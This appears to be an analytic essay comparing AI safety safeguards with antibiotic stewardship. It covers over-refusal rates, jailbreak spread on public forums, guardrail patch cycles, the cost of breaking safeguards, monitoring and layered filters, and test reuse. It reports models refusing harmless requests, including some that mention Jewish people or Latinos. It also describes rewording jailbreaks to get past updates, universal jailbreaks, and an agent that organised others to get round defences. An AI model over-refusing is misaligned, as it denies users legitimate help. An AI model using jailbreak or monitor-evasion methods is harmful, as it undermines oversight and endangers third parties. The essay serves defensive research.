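The median refusal rate was about 3% on OR-Bench's harmless prompts and about 0.6% on BOLD, a set of ordinary sentence openings taken from Wikipedia. These are shares of harmless prompts, whereas the CDC's 30% for hospital antibiotics is the share of all prescriptions that are bad. The equivalent for AI would be needless refusals as a share of all refusals, and that share can be large. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 0.6% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests it refuses 950 harmful ones and about 6,000 harmless ones, so 86% of its refusals are needless.

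Needless refusals also affect some users more than others. In a third collection of prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of the harmless ones that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Llama-3-8B declined to respond to a prompt that described its writer as proud to be Jewish, in case the answer seemed discriminatory. The names of these groups have probably come to trigger refusals.

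### Whether models that refuse more are harder to attack

Across their 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it answered harmful ones (*r* = −0.032). If over-refusal protected models, those that refused more harmless prompts should have answered fewer harmful ones. They concluded that a model's refusal rate is essentially useless for predicting its vulnerability.

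That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends heavily on one model. Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still answered many of the harmful ones. Leaving it out of the published OR-Bench figures changes the correlation to about −0.4. With only 20 models left, this could be chance, but it is what we would expect if cautious models were somewhat safer. Airavata's refusals were also inconsistent between tests, since it refused fewer than 3% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

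Qi and colleagues found a trade-off within a single model, their guardrail, but the relationship across models can still be weak. Models differ in how well they tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, as well as in how readily they refuse. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, so a developer whose model over-refuses may be able to fix that without giving up protection.

The audit provides less evidence about attacks than about plain requests because its harmful prompts were not jailbreaks. Its models were also mostly one to three years old. Harmful compliance is also hard to judge. When Al Hasan and Biswas repeated the scoring with a second judge, the two judges agreed closely on over-refusal (*r* = 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (*r* = 0.356). On one collection, the first judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful compliance at 0.11% and the second at 1.12%. Most disagreements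 concerned partial answers and answers with disclaimers.

### Needless refusals in newer models

Developers publish a system card with each major model that describes how they tested it. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the model has one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models, and it still responds safely to most single harmful requests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also reports very low rates of needless refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

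Cybersecurity is different because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Anthropic reports that on cyber-related coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. For Claude Fable 5.1, which has stronger cyber abilities, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and expects its classifiers to keep blocking some legitimate uses. These classifiers make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Choosing a wide margin resembles starting a seriously ill patient on a broad-spectrum drug before the laboratory results arrive, which is defensible as long as someone reviews the choice later.

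In OpenAI's newest figures, from its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the refusal rate for harmless cyber requests, a reader can't tell how much of the increase came from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to refuse.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a new public index that combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless requests on the same subjects into one score, with more weight on the refusals. The company, which tests AI models independently, started with harms that almost everyone condemns and left out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. Auditors would also find it hardest to agree on which refusals were needless in those areas.

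### What refused users do next

A patient who is refused an antibiotic may recover, return to the doctor or buy the drug elsewhere. Users refused by an AI system have similar options, but a benchmark can't show which they choose, because it sends each prompt once and records the answer.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when a classifier flagged a prompt meant for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Many app users could therefore get an answer without doing anything, much as a patient might if a pharmacist substituted a narrower drug for the one prescribed. Programmers who used the model through the API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

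Other users can switch to an open-weight model. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), people can remove the refusals trained into such models with few resources. AISI also found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A refusal may therefore set a determined attacker back by only a few months of AI progress.

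None of these sources reports how many refused users reword their request, give up or go elsewhere, so there is little evidence on displacement. AI companies could measure it from their own logs. When a classifier blocks prompts that score above a threshold, those just above it should be much like those just below it. Comparing what the two groups of users do over the following week would show the effect of the refusal itself. It would also test one of the better arguments for restraint in refusing, that needless refusals lead ordinary users to look for jailbreaks.

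### Jailbreaks on public forums

For *Do Anything Now*, the classic record of attacks in circulation, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They found 131 communities of similar prompts, which they could follow across forums, chat servers and websites.

The jailbreak prompts spread as people copied and revised them. People first shared them mostly in online communities, then increasingly on websites that collect prompts, where visitors can find one without contacting its writer. A small group of 28 accounts did much of the sustained work, refining their jailbreaks over more than 100 days. Five prompts succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. The researchers measured how long a prompt stayed online, which may differ from how long it kept working.

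After OpenAI changed its safeguards in November 2023, Shen and colleagues found that about 70% of the attack prompts they tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when they reworded a tenth of the text in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. The update had blocked particular wordings better than the underlying approach.

Selection could work in this kind of environment, because the update blocked most of the existing prompts but lightly altered versions of a few could still get through. Showing that the update made those versions spread would require evidence that people on the forums adopted them afterwards. The researchers did the rewording themselves, so their test shows that rewording could get a prompt past the update, but not how often attackers did this.

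Attackers don't need to adapt if a developer leaves an old weakness in place. *Security Stress Test* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a public jailbreak that was written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor and worked unchanged on the new model. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time across several kinds of dangerous request. An attack that still works unchanged after an update has met no effective safeguard, so its survival is a gap in protection rather than resistance.

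### Six updates to one company's guardrail

Forum posts show what attackers share, but not how companies respond. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent record from Sangfor, a Chinese security firm whose guardrail screens messages to its customers' AI systems. It describes how Sangfor partly automated the guardrail's updates starting in April 2026.

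Security staff first confirm that the guardrail is failing in a new way and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, in about five hours. It takes another three hours to check these and select the ones that the current guardrail gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some easier ones for balance. Training takes six more hours, so an update takes about 16 hours in total, or 24 if the guardrail needs an extra stage of reinforcement learning. The older manual process took 40 to 90 hours. These times don't include how long a threat circulated before anyone noticed it.

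In the first two months, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and the system closed 14 of them without a human taking over. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Previously, the company could handle at most three or four new threats a month.

Ming and colleagues tested every version of the guardrail on six of the threats. They report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the guardrail misses harmful messages or blocks harmless ones.

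| Update | Threat that prompted it | Original guardrail | Just before this update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| 2 | Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| 3 | Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| 5 | Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
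| 6 | Requests disguised with mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

This sequence of updates could have occurred without each patch provoking the next attack. Updates 2, 3 and 4 dealt with subjects that the guardrail had never learned to block. Ming and colleagues say that such gaps come to light mainly through customers. For example, a bank might notice gambling requests getting through, which can happen without anyone having adapted to the guardrail. The staff found new jailbreak techniques through customers' feedback, their own tests, research papers and security forums, and some of those techniques could have arisen without any knowledge of Sangfor's guardrail.

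The role-play update looks even less like a response to evolving attackers. The original guardrail already caught 97.4% of harmful role-play messages, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After the fifth update, it caught 97.7% of the harmful messages and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. The main fault here was overuse of blocking, which more training corrected.

The scores also show that earlier patches did not create the later weaknesses. The original guardrail scored lower on each of the six threats than the version updated for that threat. For the last five threats, patches aimed at other threats had already raised the score before the matching update. The earlier gains also lasted, and the final version scored at least 96 on all six.

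In one contrary result, the extra stage of reinforcement learning in the fifth update raised the scores on all five threats covered so far but lowered the score on mathematical disguises, which the guardrail had not yet trained on, from 73.2 to 68.7. Practice on known attacks can apparently slightly weaken protection against unknown ones. However, the lower score was still well above the original guardrail's 58.0, and in the first update the same stage slightly raised the score on a threat that was not covered until later.

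The scores can't show whether a patch changed attackers' behavior, and a new threat that appears after a patch wasn't necessarily caused by it. Once Sangfor blocked requests in classical Chinese, some people may have switched to mathematical symbols. That would be selection among attacks, even though the guardrail had become no weaker against symbols. To find out, Sangfor would have to count each type of attack in its traffic before and after every patch.

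### How long it takes to break a safeguard

AISI has recorded how much work it takes to break the safeguards of leading models. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. They had found one in every system they tested by the time of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released by October 2025. For AI safeguards, the effort needed to find a jailbreak is more informative than its existence, whereas a doctor would be alarmed by a drug to which some strain of every species was resistant.

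An expert needed 10 minutes to get one leading model to answer requests for help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to do the same with another released six months later. The first attack used a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new jailbreak. AISI attributes the increase in effort to extra layers of protection, including new safety training and real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of the jailbreaks that testers find.

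If safeguards wore out as antibiotics do, one might have expected the later model to fail sooner, because attackers had had six more months to learn from one another. But the two models were different systems, and AISI doesn't present the comparison as a general trend. Progress was much slower outside biological misuse, and basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. AISI found little connection between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097). It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into safeguards, which suggests that the weakest ones were neglected rather than worn out.

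Newer tests show the same spread. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker must spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models. In July 2026, FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

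Better tools are also reducing the human effort that attacks require. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do more of the work, hours of expert labour will be a poorer measure of safety. A model that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take much less human effort now, even if its safeguards haven't changed. The safeguards would then have become less effective because attack tools improved, and using the safeguards less would not have prevented this.

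Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the most recent picture. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. (Its tests concern chemical and biological weapons.)

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

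Gray Swan also ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against a range of models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of the contestants (1,179) succeeded at least once, averaging 133 successes each. If attackers outside contests are similar, a few skilled people produce most of the working attacks, and it matters a great deal how quickly others can copy them.

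### Why these records can't settle the matter

An attacker who succeeds has little reason to tell the company, so the number of recorded successes depends on how well the company monitors for them. Suppose attackers succeed 100 times in one quarter and the company detects 10. In the next quarter they succeed 80 times, but the company monitors better and detects 40. Recorded successes have quadrupled, even though actual successes have fallen by a fifth. Hospitals face a similar problem when they test only the patients whose treatment has failed.

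Counting successful attacks also gives a trivial one the same weight as a dangerous one. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a common severity scale that rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compares it to the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. If companies adopted the scale, they could check whether the jailbreaks that survive an update are more dangerous than the ones it stopped.

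The attackers and the models also change from one record to the next. A contest that attracts more experts will produce a higher success rate against the same model. A model that gains new abilities may become a more attractive target in the same month it gets a better safeguard.

Above all, the records lack an untreated comparison group like the placebo villages in Niger. Developers, for good reasons, give each update to everybody as soon as it is ready, so nobody sees what attackers would have done without it. For less serious harms, such as help with gambling, a company like Sangfor could send each update to a random half of its customers a few weeks early and count every type of attack on both halves. If updates breed new attacks, those attacks should appear sooner or more often among the customers who got the update first. Attackers who moved between the halves would blur the result,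 as bacteria spreading between neighbouring villages might have done in Niger.

Testing whether a safeguard wears out would take a different design. Researchers could keep two identical copies of a protected model unchanged for a year, one open to the public and the other private. Every few months, new teams of equal skill would try to break each copy, using the best tools available and any attacks that had become public. Both copies would probably become easier to break as tools improved. There would be evidence that use itself had weakened the safeguard only if this happened faster for the public copy. The private copy would need to differ enough from models already in use that attacks on those models did not also work on it.

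## Proposals to ration or target AI safety measures

No one has yet documented an AI safeguard becoming less effective with use, but several proposals for managing safeguards already resemble antimicrobial stewardship. Most would target safeguards more precisely rather than reduce their use. Holding safeguards in reserve makes most sense for tests and detectors, which lose their value once developers tune a model on the results.

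### Chassang's case for treating agents like bacteria

Chassang has made the fullest published use of the comparison with antibiotics. He starts from the risk that AI agents learn to get round weak safeguards and pass the method on, much as low doses of an antibiotic favour resistant bacteria. He reads the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as an example of such spread. One agent picked up another's findings from a message board and went on to organise hundreds of others.

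On this view, a laboratory that runs agents under weak security harms everyone else by giving the agents practice at getting round defences. Antibiotic overuse also harms outsiders, but through too much treatment rather than too little protection. Chassang proposes looking for misalignment early, containing the agent, and tracing every file it created or opened so that other agents can't use them.

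Chassang would also regulate stress tests. Researchers breed resistant bacteria to learn how resistance develops, as Toprak's team did with the morbidostat, and biosafety rules for such work get stricter as the risk rises. Experiments that extend an AI system's abilities or look for ways around safeguards would face similar rules. Laboratories would register the riskiest experiments with an independent body and meet requirements for containment, logging, access and incident reporting. The rules would depend on what the training might produce and on the model it starts from. This seems right for automated attackers such as GPT-Red, which acquired much of their skill during training.

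Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, worry more about too little exposure. They argue that a safeguard tested once against a fixed list of attacks soon goes out of date, and note that jailbreaks often appear within days of a guardrail update. They want developers to keep stress-testing systems under controlled conditions after release, so that small failures lead to improvements before a large one happens. This is compatible with Chassang's proposal, since Jin and Lee would run the tests in simulations or on a small scale. The experiments that trained attackers and defenders together support both sides, because both the defenders and the attackers improved with practice.

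Chassang's simulated economy offers a separate argument for restraint. Some agents in it, called enforcers, give humans a share *s* of their beer and refuse to trade with selfish agents. If a fraction *u* of the population is selfish, selfish agents can trade only with one another and expand in proportion to *u*. Enforcers expand in proportion to (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*), because they give some of their beer away. Selfish agents therefore grow faster once

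$$u > \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

If enforcers give away half their beer, they start to lose when a third of the population is selfish. Chassang's "pragmatic" enforcers avoid this by relaxing their rules when too few others follow them. In simulations with language-model agents, pragmatic enforcers delivered 4,334 units of beer to humans and strict ones delivered 3,472, though sharing declined over time with both. A similar argument would apply to refusals if strict models lost most of their users to lax ones. The argument would justify dropping refusals that drive away many of a developer's users and prevent little harm.

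Chassang acknowledges that agents, unlike bacteria, plan ahead, and so proposes counterinsurgency as a second model. Insurgents are few and survive by hiding in a larger population, so a government depends on what civilians are willing to tell it. Because a central monitor can't watch every interaction between AI agents, the counterpart for AI would be to train ordinary agents to recognise misconduct in the agents they interact with, keep the evidence and report it clearly.

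### Withholding only the dangerous part of an answer

Safe-completion, the training method OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, is the AI counterpart to a narrow-spectrum antibiotic. Yuan and colleagues show why judging the request alone is unreliable. They asked o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse, the same technical question about fireworks in two wordings. It fully answered the neutral version and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

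In safe-completion training, one grader scores how safe an answer is (*s*) and another how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

If the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, a complete but dangerous answer might score 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general overview without the dangerous details 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training therefore favours the overview. If even an overview would be unsafe, the model can still earn a moderate reward by explaining its refusal and suggesting an alternative.

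Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides safety training. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's safety policy judged answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Smaller model, refusal training | Smaller model, safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
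|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. Among unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. However, in automated grading, the smaller safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illegal acts. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

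Safe-completion depends more on its graders than refusal training does, because it is harder to tell whether an answer contains too much detail than whether a model refused. If the safety grader missed the harm in a dangerous answer, that answer could score 0.9, and training would favor it over the overview, which scored 0.6. The human reviewers' ratings show no sign that this happened on a large scale.

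Both versions of the smaller model had the same amount of safety training, so the gain came from targeting it differently. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, making refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. In either case, refusing too broadly mainly harms the person who asked, who may be a virology student.

### Checking who is asking

A doctor can send a sample to the laboratory before choosing a drug. An AI developer can't test a user's intentions, but it can check the user's identity and profession. This matters most in cybersecurity, where Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's partners had found earlier models refusing legitimate work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access:

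| Model | Intended users | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Standard |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group of defenders, at first those protecting critical infrastructure | Fewest refusals, including for authorised test attacks, with stricter verification and monitoring |

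Safeguards still block verified defenders from stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to permit more requests, not to be more capable. Its successor, GPT‑6 Cyber, is more capable and more restricted. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a major advance in finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers can use it at first.

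Verification helps because the ratio of harmless to malicious requests that a filter blocks can vary widely between groups. Suppose 1% of the public's cybersecurity requests are malicious, but only 0.01% of those from verified professionals are, and a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 10% of harmless ones. For every malicious request it stops, it blocks about 10 harmless ones from the public and about 1,050 from the professionals. A looser filter for professionals would let many of those harmless requests through at little extra risk.

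Better targeting can mean using a strong treatment more often. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (2026) compared a learned prescribing policy with random prescribing. The learned policy chose the broad-spectrum drug more often (57% against 34%), yet it ended with less resistance (48% against 63%) and cured more patients (48% against 33%). This shows that counting doses can be a poor way to judge stewardship. Random prescribing is a very low bar, however, so the result is little evidence of how the policy would compare with a good doctor.

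A verified professional may have bad intentions or lose control of an account, so an identity check has a weakness that a laboratory test doesn't. OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins to protect accounts. Standard safeguards that are too strict hinder legitimate researchers who lack verification.

### Catching misuse and new attacks early

Surveillance can make even a weak detector useful if an attacker has to get past it many times. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current, assumes that building a biological weapon would take at least a hundred questions to a model. Suppose a monitor catches only 5% of such questions, and a single catch leads to a ban and a report to the police. The chance of catching the attacker within 100 questions is then:

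$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

Repetition thus favours the defender when each attempt risks a ban, but not when an attacker can retry without penalty. With 200 such attackers, about one would still be expected to escape. Redwood Research would respond to several serious attempts by closing the service or tightening monitoring, which is the opposite of rationing.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If a tenth of the attackers know a trick that always fools it, the monitor cannot catch more than 90% of the attackers, no matter how many questions they ask.

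Redwood Research proposes a system that reads the forums where people post new jailbreaks, tests each one, and writes training examples for the filters. A person would approve each update, because attackers might post misleading examples to corrupt the training. Sangfor's partly automated updates, which take about 16 hours, show that much of this is practical.

Hospitals pool data on resistance, and AI companies have a similar reason to share reports of attacks. A jailbreak found on one company's model may work on others, so a company that patches it and says nothing can leave its competitors' users exposed. The reports should reach other companies before the public, since a published jailbreak also helps attackers.

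Too much surveillance reduces ordinary users' privacy. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, human reviewers will read about 1,000 of every million of them. Redwood Research thinks people should not expect their requests to powerful models to be private.

### Changing defences

Some hospitals rotate antibiotics, though a European trial found no clear difference between two ways of rotating them. An AI developer could likewise rotate its filters, but attackers won't forget an old jailbreak while a filter is out of use.

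Suppose a company has three filters and an attacker has found a way past one of them. If the company picks a filter at random for each request, the attacker gets through a third of the time. If it runs all three on every request, the attacker must also get past the other two. Layering is therefore safer than rotation when the company can afford to run every filter. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for a similar reason, but toxicity limits how many they can combine. False alarms similarly limit how many filters a company can layer. Three filters that each block 1% of harmless requests could together block almost 3%.

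Choosing monitors at random works better when getting caught leads to a ban. In the same example, an attacker who makes ten requests, each checked by a randomly chosen monitor, has a 1 in 59,049 chance of facing the monitor they can beat every time. Redwood Research suggests random choice partly to save money, since a company doesn't have to run every expensive check on every request.

None of this helps much if the defences all fail on the same inputs. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that a group of similar guard models did poorly because their outputs were so alike that the group behaved much like a single model. Adding two detectors of a different kind, which flag unfamiliar text, raised the share of misaligned answers caught to an average of seven percentage points above that of one guard model. On some tests, though,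 no method caught even 20% of misaligned answers.

### Keeping tests and detectors in reserve

The closest AI counterpart to a Reserve antibiotic is a safety test. Each time developers adjust a model in response to its score, the test becomes a less reliable measure of how safe the model is.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, worked out how quickly this can happen. Suppose a laboratory has *n* test prompts and measures the failure rates of *m* versions of a model. Any score differs a little from the true failure rate, because the prompts are only a sample. If the laboratory chooses all the versions in advance, the largest error is roughly:

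$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

If it uses each score to choose the next version, the error can grow to roughly:

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

The second formula also gives the error if the laboratory splits its prompts into *m* fresh batches and uses each batch once. Naive reuse of the whole test can therefore waste most of the benefit of having a large one. With 10,000 prompts, the errors are:

| Versions measured | All chosen in advance | Each chosen after seeing earlier scores |
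|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

After 100 rounds of tuning, the true failure rate could be about 12% when the reported rate is 2%. These figures are rough worst cases, and the gap will usually be smaller for a developer who isn't trying to exploit the test. Still, Dwork and colleagues note that in Kaggle's data-analysis contests, contestants often score better on the test set they use repeatedly than on a fresh one.

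Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed the effect on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could really predict the labels more than 50% of the time. They kept attributes that happened to match the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier appeared more than 63% accurate on the test set.

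This result comes from many small coincidences added together. Each chosen attribute has, by chance, a correlation of about 0.015 with the test labels. Adding 500 of them gives a signal of about 7.5 against random variation of about 22 (the square root of 500). That signal is a third of a standard deviation, which is enough to make 63% of the predictions correct on the test items but doesn't improve predictions on new ones.

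Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what the analyst learns about the test set:

1. The analyst chooses something to measure, such as a failure rate, and measures it on the training set.
2. A program measures the same thing on the test set, which the analyst never sees.
3. If the two results are close, the program returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that it held up.
4. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the test result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

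The noise works because tuning exploits accidents in individual test items. One item among 10,000 can change an average by at most 0.0001. Noise of around 0.01 is a hundred times larger, so it almost completely hides the effect of any single item but leaves a real difference of 0.05 visible. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with the reusable holdout, the false 63% disappeared. In theory, the number of questions a test set can answer grows exponentially with its size, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

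An AI developer could limit how often its training team sees results from a jailbreak test and add noise to the scores. OpenAI already uses simpler versions of this idea. It reserves the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks for testing and keeps its misalignment monitors' flags out of the reward. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes a related recommendation. It measures how much worse a model does on safety requirements in general than on those it trained on, and its guarantees require the developer to finalize the model before the evaluation begins.

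Tests also resemble antibiotics in that overuse harms people other than the user. A developer who tunes on a test gets a better score, while customers and regulators who trust the score bear the risk. But new test prompts are much easier to make than new antibiotics. New prompts are also necessary, since even an unused test goes out of date when attackers invent new methods.

Keeping a test in reserve leaves nobody unprotected because a test doesn't block anything, but keeping a filter in reserve can. Chassang's proposal to reserve the most capable models for monitoring and intervention falls between these cases. It would deny those models to customers who could have used them, including people defending their own systems. The benefit also might not last if developers trained agents on the reserved models' verdicts, because the agents could adapt to those models without ever interacting with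 them. The attacks on MELON showed that unfamiliarity by itself offers little protection.

### The cost of leaving a known hole open

In computer security, people don't save a working patch for later. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, agree that fixing one jailbreak at a time is a losing strategy, because attacks take much less effort to make than defences. But they blame the design of the systems, not overuse of the fixes.

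Williams-King and colleagues draw their main comparison with memory errors, which can let an attacker use data to take control of a program. These errors make up about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities. Decades of patches failed to eliminate them, whereas newer programming languages prevent most of them from the start. Language models have a similar weakness, because they receive the developer's instructions and the user's text in a single stream. Williams-King and colleagues report that for 22 months, a user could override the developer's instructions in OpenAI's models with one short sentence.

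They predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers found more principled defences. That now looks too pessimistic about prompt injection, since training against an adapting attacker made GPT-5.6 much harder to fool. But such training offers no guarantees, which are expensive to provide. Williams-King and colleagues cite a 400,000-line NASA program that costs about $30 million a year to keep at 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, compared with 15 to 50 in ordinary professional software.

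The security approach is to keep several imperfect layers of defence on all the time until better designs are available. If two independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, 1% get through. Switching one layer off to preserve its effectiveness would raise that to 10% for as long as it stayed off.

The harm from such a gap depends on what the model can do. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model, with its safeguards off, solved AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs. Anyone who gets past the safeguards on such a model gains at least some of that ability.

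If a known jailbreak succeeds 100 times a day, holding back a finished fix for 30 days would allow another 3,000 successful uses. If those uses were attacks on computer networks, most of the victims would be people who had never used the model. A company that can retrain a filter within a day also gains much less by holding back a fix than a hospital gains by reserving a last-resort drug.
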